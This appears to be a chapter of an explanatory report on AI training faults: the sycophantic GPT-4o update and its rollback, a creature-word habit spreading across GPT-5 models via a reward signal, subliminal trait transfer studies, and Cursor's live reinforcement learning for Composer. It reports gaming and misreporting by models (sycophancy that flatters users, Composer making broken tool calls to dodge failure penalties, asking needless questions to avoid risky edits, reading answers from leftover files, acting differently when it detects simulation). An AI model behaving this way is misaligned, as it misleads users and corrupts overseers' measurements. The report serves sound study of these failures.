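OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in its Model Spec. Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas ChatGPT was now misleading people who had asked for ordinary advice.

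OpenAI also ran A/B tests of a handful of candidate versions, and one that staff called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

The last check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff chat with a new model to see whether it behaves well. Some said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

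The decision to release the update was more defensible at the time than it looks now. The testers' complaint was vague, a few employees' tastes may differ from those of millions of users, and a firm that lets any uneasy tester block a release will sometimes block a good one. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had raised false alarms before. However, the testers were the only people checking for this kind of fault, so good results on other checks were no reason to dismiss their warning. OpenAI could have asked them for examples, turned these into a test and run it on the old and new versions before deciding.

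### Why the A/B test favoured the faulty version

An A/B test can't reveal a fault that raises the number it measures. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 10% of honest replies and 14% of flattering ones. If the old version flatters in 10% of its replies and the new one in 40%, the thumbs-up rate rises from 10.4% to 11.6%, and the new version looks better.

| Version | Thumbs-up from honest replies | Thumbs-up from flattering replies | Total |
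|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 14% = 1.4% | 10.4% |
| New | 60% × 10% = 6% | 40% × 14% = 5.6% | 11.6% |

The new version wins by 1.2 percentage points entirely because it flatters more. A test with more users only measures this difference more precisely, which makes the firm more confident in the wrong version.

OpenAI also counted user approval more than once. Thumbs ratings helped train the model, and the A/B test then used similar ratings to judge it. Choosing the most popular of several candidate models probably favoured flattery again, much as choosing the highest-scoring of many replies did in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

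A longer test might have caught the fault if users grew tired of the flattery and left. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but the finding shows that frequent use is poor evidence that a product is good for people.

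A better test doesn't rely on user approval. Researchers often ask a model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer, and count how often the suggestion changes the reply. This method works only for questions with a known answer. To judge whether praise for a business plan is excessive, the firm needs a person or another model to assess the plan.

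### Five days in April

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release reached all users, and complaints began |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began the rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback was complete for free users, with paying users to follow that day |

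Detection took about three days, and containment took about two. The first public sign came sooner. On 26 April, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement. The company has not published how many of them saw the faulty replies, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that the average user opened ChatGPT on three days a week, that everyone used the default model, and that the update was fully live from Friday to Sunday:

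> 500 million × 3/7 ≈ 214 million users a day
>
> 214 million × 3 days ≈ 640 million daily visits

A person who used ChatGPT on all three days counts as three visits here. Monday, when the new instructions were already in place, adds about 214 million more. If we invent a rate of one visit in 1,000 leading to seriously harmful advice, the three days would have produced 640,000 such cases.

A staged release to 1% of users would have limited the exposure to 6.4 million visits if OpenAI had found the fault just as quickly. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, who liked it, and public complaints after the full release changed its mind.

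### A new prompt before the rollback

OpenAI's first fix was to change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software puts before every conversation. OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be direct and avoid flattery, according to the programmer Willison (2025), who published a comparison of leaked copies.

A prompt change is fast because the firm edits a few lines of text without changing the model's parameters, and the new text applies to the next request. To roll back the update, OpenAI had to replace the model itself across a service with hundreds of millions of users, which it did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

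A prompt change is also weaker because the training had adjusted the model's parameters to make flattering replies more likely, and an instruction only pushes against that tendency. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point at the time. The instruction may work in an ordinary chat but fail in a long one, or when the user asks for encouragement. It also protects only the product that includes it, and developers who build their own apps on a model usually write their own instructions.

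A prompt change that works quickly can mislead engineers about the cause of a fault. An OpenAI employee initially said that the original system prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the prompt's line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the fault. If OpenAI had stopped at the new prompt, the faulty model would have stayed in use.

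OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman had written on the Sunday that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had made the model too flattering (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

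So the rollback removed the worst of the flattery and kept some of it. Knight's engineers did not know that the old code they restored would fail, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly criticised the version his company restored. The flattery in that version also suggests that the three-day detection time is too short. In March, Altman and other managers had received many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the fault began with the March update, OpenAI took about a month to act on it, and then acted only on the more extreme version.

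### Did the promised changes work?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to its testers' judgement, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. The last promise is the easiest for outsiders to check, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now describe changes as small as a new setting for how long the model thinks. But when Georgetown Law reviewed the other promises in July 2025, it found that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

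Later models flattered less, at least on OpenAI's own tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, quotes the results. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

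Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This outside assessment makes it likely that the gains are real, but a low sycophancy score could also mean that a model has learned to flatter more subtly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that training against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only when it would be obvious (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

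The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also still uses user preferences in some of its training. The *GPT-5 System Card* says that the program that chooses which model answers a question keeps learning from which replies users prefer, along with other signals such as measured correctness.

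### Harms alleged in lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding and one from the state of Florida, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Eight more states sued later that year.

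Many of these cases concern GPT-4o, but the April update was live for less than a week, so few of the conversations can have involved it. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, point to drug advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave him on 31 May, a month after the rollback (Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*).

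The lawsuits are therefore weak evidence of how much damage the April update did. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o could be dangerous to vulnerable people both before the update and after OpenAI withdrew it. Courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused these deaths, and some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI said that Nelson used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available.

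### Retiring a model that people were attached to

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and had forgotten their rapport, and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. On 14 October it promised a new version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked in GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

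OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice the second time it tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced on 29 January 2026 that the model would be removed on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. Even so, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them were trying to build their own versions.

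According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company kept to the date, but business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still build on the model after that, so removing it from ChatGPT did not strictly retire it.

Attachment makes it harder to retire a faulty model because the people who protest are the ones who like how it behaves. Users whom the model has convinced of a false idea may be among its keenest defenders. User approval had led OpenAI to release the April update, and now led the company to keep GPT-4o in use for another six months. The delay may have done serious harm. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model had advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this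 from her doctors (Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026)).

Some users told OpenAI that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and needed time to switch. Removing a chatbot that a lonely person talks to every day can itself cause distress. Not everyone wanted a less agreeable chatbot, either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the online user discussions it studied. These are good reasons to give notice and help people move to another model, but weaker reasons to keep offering the old one to people it may harm.

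OpenAI tried to make its newer models appeal to users who missed GPT-4o. It says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds or pick a preset style. One of those styles, "Nerdy", was the source of a different fault in the GPT-5 models. A firm can thus pass a trait from one model to the next without reusing the old model's parameters or outputs, if it designs the new model to satisfy people who liked the old one. A model can be warm without flattering users, but a firm that measures its success by whether those users are happy will find it hard to tell warmth from flattery.

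## OpenAI's GPT-5 models: a habit passed from one model to the next

Between November 2025 and April 2026, successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. The fault was mostly harmless, and some users liked it. The case is useful because OpenAI traced in detail how the fault spread from one reward signal into other settings and then into a later model. The flattering GPT-4o update did far more damage, but OpenAI never published comparable evidence of how it arose.

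### From a word count to a reward signal

*Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published on 29 April 2026, describes the investigation. Users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming.

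GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned the creatures even more often, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT offered several preset personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science and philosophy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions:

> 66.7% ÷ 2.5% ≈ 27 times its share of responses

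Responses without the Nerdy personality made up 97.5% of the total but contained only 33.3% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the models had picked up a fashion from the internet. The personality's instructions explained some of the difference, but the rise from release to release made OpenAI suspect the training.

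OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to search answers that the models had written during training. For each task, it compared the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave answers with these words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If the words had no effect on the scores, that figure would have been about half.

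OpenAI has not published how much higher the scores were. The signal may have favoured playfulness in general rather than goblins specifically, and goblins may have been more common in playful answers. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answers. The effect on the model would be similar in either case, because training makes the wording of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score.

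OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions. Yet OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if the rate had tripled from 3% to 9% with the instructions, it would also have roughly tripled without them, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.3%. This is OpenAI's main evidence that the habit spread from one setting to the others. It is not conclusive, since some other part of the training could have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a better test, but OpenAI has not reported one.

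### Why a habit spreads between settings

ChatGPT's personalities share one model's parameters and differ in their instructions, so training that makes "goblin" more likely under one set of instructions can make it more likely under all of them.

How far a habit spreads varies a lot. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this with an experiment modelled on OpenAI's goblins. They gave a small model the first sentence of the Nerdy instructions, told it to mention goblins in every answer, and had it respond to 10,000 ordinary requests. They then trained other copies of small models on these answers, each under a single set of instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an order to play an angel or a merchant. Finally, they counted mentions of goblins in the copies' answers under different instructions.

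This habit and three others generally spread further when the training instructions left the model's internal activity close to what it was without special instructions. The order of training also mattered, as these averages for three sets of instructions show.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the special instructions | Goblin rate under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| With special instructions only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
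| Without special instructions only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First without, then with | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with special instructions barely affected the model's other answers unless the model already had the habit. In a model that did, the training raised the habit's rate in those answers from 46.4% to 68.0%. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Once a model mentions goblins in ordinary conversation, further training of a single personality may strengthen the habit in all its answers.

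Zhao and colleagues' experiment is only loosely comparable to what happened at OpenAI. They used much smaller models and trained them to imitate answers that all contained goblins, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward and mentioned goblins only occasionally.

The experiment also suggests a way to contain a habit during training. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in answers that the original model had written without special instructions, the goblin rate in one model fell from 39.4% to 4.0% in other settings but stayed high in the setting where they wanted goblins.

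### The loop through model-written examples

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. A reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses answers written by its models for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
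5. The model trained on these examples mentions goblins even more readily.

The fourth step can carry the habit into a new model. If OpenAI also drops the Nerdy instructions when it reuses an answer, the new model learns to mention goblins without being asked to be playful.

Selecting answers by their scores can make the habit more common, even if each model only reproduces the proportions in its training data. As an invented example, suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and those answers are twice as likely as others to become training examples. About 2% of the examples then mention goblins. If each new model matches the rate in its training examples and OpenAI keeps selecting answers in the same way, the share of examples that mention goblins rises to about 4%, then 7.5%, then 14% over the next three rounds.

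When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, its next model, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, but that most uses of "frog" were relevant to the conversation.

### Why retiring the personality was not enough

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say this was "to simplify options and improve response quality" and don't mention goblins. Withdrawing the personality would have removed about two-thirds of goblin mentions if the rate in other responses stayed the same, and OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also stopped using the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

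But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The new model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI had also removed GPT-5.1, the model in which it first noticed the habit, from ChatGPT on 11 March, but the habit continued in later models. OpenAI could not fix GPT-5.5 by deleting code, as Knight could have done with Power Peg, because the model had learned the habit.

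OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added a line to Codex's system prompt telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users spotted the line shortly after the release in April, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that the attention prompted OpenAI to explain itself.

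Like the new prompt that OpenAI wrote for GPT-4o, the instruction suppressed the habit without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

About four months passed between the first word count and the discovery that Nerdy was involved. At the end of April, OpenAI was still relying on an instruction to contain the habit in Codex. It could have stopped training GPT-5.5 and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model had seen the affected examples, but repeating that much training to stop the model mentioning goblins would have been hard to justify. If the reward had favoured wrong drug doses, restarting would have been the better choice, but OpenAI would have needed to know about the fault during training.

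### Why a small test missed the habit

An outsider who tried to reproduce the habit mostly failed. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of simple tests on five GPT-5 models. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When the tester asked the models what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, only two of 50 answers mentioned goblins. The tester took this as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback had caused the habit. OpenAI's investigation later traced the habit to a reward signal.

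Short tests often miss rare habits. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the rate then rises by 175%. Someone who reads 50 answers still has an 87% chance of seeing no goblins. A firm that searches a million answers for the word would find it in 2,750 of them, up from 1,000. OpenAI had this much traffic, but it also needed an employee to suggest which word to search for.

### Traits that a word search can't find

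Mentions of goblins are easy to find by searching for the word, but no single word identifies flattery or dishonesty. A model may also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, as the owl experiment with number sequences showed.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this can happen with ordinary sentences. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences many times each. The sentences covered unrelated subjects such as software and microscopes. A second model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a filter removed any that contained words connected with the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and, for comparison, another copy on paraphrases by a model that had not been given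 a favourite animal.

They then asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The copy trained by the dolphin-preferring model chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than the comparison copy. The difference was 11 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, while for owls it was too uncertain to count as an effect. A new copy trained on the dolphin-preferring model's paraphrases of insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies, still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

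The experiment covered only animal preferences, and the same model wrote the data and learned from them. The researchers looked through paraphrases that another model had flagged and found nine that softened or reversed an insult, but they did not have people check more broadly whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments with number sequences, the hidden transfer disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small set of added parameters. It also depended on using the same standing instructions in training and testing. In one case, a model trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the training instructions, but in only 13% when given no instructions.

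Gisler and colleagues trained their models through OpenAI's commercial service, whose training method is not public, so their result may depend on a similar shortcut. OpenAI's own fix, filtering out creature words, removes the training examples that show the habit openly and probably removes most of the problem. But it keeps every other answer written by a model with the habit, and the experiments give conflicting results on whether those answers are safe to train on.

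### Records of where training data came from

A firm can find suspect examples without knowing what words to look for if it records where each one came from. The record would need to include:

- the model that wrote the answer and the instructions it was following
- the reward signals that scored it
- every training set that included it, and every model trained on that set, including models still in training.

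Suppose a firm has 10 million training examples. A model with a Nerdy personality wrote 200,000 of them, and 3,000 of those mention a creature. A word filter would find only the 3,000. If the firm has recorded where each example came from and which models use it, it can find all 200,000 as soon as it suspects the personality, and can see which unfinished models are using them. It may not want to discard so many mostly good answers, so it could train two small models, one with them and one without, and compare the results. OpenAI described a search for particular words but has not disclosed whether it keeps such records.

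The record should include the scores because a trait may pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. The small models saw no text from the judge, but in 17 of 48 test settings their preferences shifted slightly but detectably towards the judge's animal.

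Even good records of where training data came from have gaps, because text from the internet usually carries no reliable label showing that a chatbot wrote it, and people who write training examples may use a chatbot without saying so. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest testing the model that writes the data as well as tracking the data's origin. If OpenAI had known to look for goblins, it could have counted them in each model's answers before reusing those answers, and might have caught the habit before GPT-5.5 learned it.

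Reading the examples in advance may not help much. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict how training on ordinary-looking datasets would change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same 64 datasets. Firms could use such a model to screen their training data, but it would still miss some effects, and even a low error rate could produce many false alarms across thousands of datasets.

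Tracing a fault from behaviour to data is therefore useful even with screening. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool that searches for unintended behaviour, such as rejecting a true fact because of how the user phrased the question, and another that traces it to particular training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used a model's internal activity to trace an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2, an openly available model, to contaminated examples of preferred answers.

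Anthropic has used tracing to find the cause of a more serious fault than the goblin habit. After it released Claude Opus 4.7, it found that training data meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, Ye and colleagues report. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, the company left that part of the training out of the next version.

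## Cursor: a coding model updated from live use every few hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding assistant, on the reactions of people who are using it. RL, or reinforcement learning, means training on a reward signal. Cursor could release nearly 600 versions of Composer in four months, which is about how long OpenAI took to trace its models' mentions of goblins to a reward signal.

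### The training cycle

A user asks Composer for a change to a program, and it reads files, runs commands and edits the code. It acquires most of its skill before any user sees it. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model practises on simulated coding sessions and gets a score for each attempt. But Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a user's computer than the user, so they also train on real sessions:

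1. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.
2. Cursor turns these responses into reward signals.
3. It trains the model on these signals.
4. It tests the new checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If nothing has got significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

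The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because training works best on answers from the current checkpoint. With older data, an update may correct behaviour that the model no longer shows, or reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" because processors sit idle between steps. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplies some of the computing, adds that a simulator can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a real user provides only one. Unlike a failed attempt in a simulator, one in live use wastes a customer's time as well as computing. Cursor therefore uses live training only to improve a model that is already good.

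Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that each round of training took 1.5 to 2 hours. He explains the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average score for making a suggestion is:

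> 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report the results of an A/B test among people who let Cursor choose the model for them:

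| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, apart from the shorter wait. If the changes are relative and users had previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the length of the test. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so Cursor may have counted the same evidence twice, as OpenAI did with its thumbs ratings.

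### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer raised its score without doing better work. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands a model sends to other programs, for example to open a file. Cursor threw away any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

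Training can produce this habit even though it never rewards a broken call. Penalizing a failed attempt makes that kind of attempt less likely and everything else more likely, including broken calls, which are never penalized. The habit also lowers the recorded failure rate. Suppose Composer would fail 60 of 100 hard tasks but makes a broken call on 30 of those 60. Cursor discards those 30 examples and counts 30 failures in 70 tasks, so the recorded rate falls from 60% to 43% while users get no more working code.

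Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and scoring them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say what revealed the problem or how long it lasted.

In the second case, Composer asked users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise as a fault because clarifying questions are often useful when a request is unclear. For reasons Cursor has not explained, the reward kept favouring questions however rare edits became. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor had left the reward alone. Its staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

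A firm that tracked only the share of edits users kept could mistake this fault for an improvement. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones.

| Composer's behaviour | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits on every request | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| Asks a question on the risky ones | 80 | 76 | 95% |

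The share of edits that users keep rises by nine percentage points, even though users get ten fewer edits that they want. Tab, by contrast, was meant to make fewer suggestions, and the number accepted held steady. Tracking the number of edits made as well as the share kept would distinguish the two cases.

Cursor has also had to correct other habits that Composer 2 picked up in simulated training, where it started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the command line. The Cursor Research Team watches for such behaviour during training and sometimes adds a reward to discourage it. The model may learn to get around each added reward, so the team has to keep monitoring even after it fixes the known faults.

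### How many checkpoints inherit a fault

If Cursor took a week to notice a fault, and released a checkpoint every five hours, the number of versions that could carry the fault would be:

> 7 days × 24 hours ÷ 5 hours ≈ 33 checkpoints

At Tab's pace, a fault that went unnoticed for a week would affect 84 to 112 versions. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a fault that went unnoticed for that long would usually have affected just one.

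The 33 checkpoints share the same week's requests, so together they don't make 33 times as many mistakes as one would. The danger is that each checkpoint trains on sessions with the previous one. If Composer has begun to avoid risky edits, those sessions contain fewer examples from which it could learn to make such edits well.

When releases are frequent, a test that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose the number of edits falls by 1% with each release, and Cursor blocks a release only for a drop of more than 3%. Every release passes, but after 33 releases the number has fallen by 28%, since 0.99³³ ≈ 0.72. A firm can catch this by also comparing each new checkpoint with one from a month earlier.

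The tests can become unreliable. The Cursor Research Team wrote that models won't have seen CursorBench's answers in training, because its tasks come from private sessions. But according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, an old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5, a later model, and gave it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of its published comparison. In a five-hour update cycle, a test with the same defect could let through one faulty checkpoint after another.

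To roll back after a week, Cursor would have to restore a checkpoint from before the fault and lose the improvements from the 33 checkpoints that followed. It could retrain on the week's sessions with a corrected reward, but those sessions would come from checkpoints it no longer used, and Jackson and colleagues warn against training on such data. Collecting new sessions with the restored checkpoint would probably be safer, though Cursor would still lose some progress.

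### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users complain when their code doesn't work, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report that helps Cursor improve its training.

There is some truth to this. Cassano says models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use with real customers. Live use also produces so many sessions that a change in users' behaviour shows up quickly.

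However, neither of Cursor's two cases supports the argument very well. Users who got broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples, so their annoyance could not lower the score. In the second case, Cursor credits its own monitoring rather than user complaints, and monitoring also works in simulators. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the model solved some simulated tasks by finding the answers in leftover files. In one, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but found part of the original in a cache. Cursor caught this with automated monitoring tools.

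Jackson and colleagues say their claim holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. Meeting that condition is the hard part, and outsiders can't check whether it has been met because Cassano declined to discuss the reward on the podcast.

Even a reward that captures what users want may not capture what is good for them. ChatGPT's users preferred a flattering model, and a programmer can prefer unsafe code. Suppose Composer writes code that connects to a bank's website. The safe version checks that the site is genuine, and the check sometimes causes an error message. The unsafe version skips it. If users keep 85% of the safe edits, and 95% of the unsafe ones unless they spot the flaw, which one user in 20 does, then they keep this share of the unsafe edits:

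> 95% × 95% ≈ 90%

Training on these reactions favours the unsafe version, although some users rejected it for the right reason. A firm can reduce this risk by having security experts or scanning software check a random sample of edits, whatever users thought of them.

Some faults also appear too late for users' immediate reactions to reveal them. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but a program that fails on 29 February, or when a shop has ten times as many customers, can appear to work for months. Zillow was hurt by a similar delay in seeing outcomes, and Cursor updates its model more often. If a fault takes 30 days to show, Cursor could release 144 checkpoints, one every five hours, before seeing any evidence of it.

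Cursor could record which checkpoint wrote each edit and check a month later whether the edit was still in the code. The results would arrive too late to be good training data, but they could show whether users' immediate reactions had become a poor guide to lasting quality. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to improve somewhat as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. Users will also respond less often, and Cassano expects Cursor will then need a longer update cycle.

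### Users who teach bad behaviour on purpose

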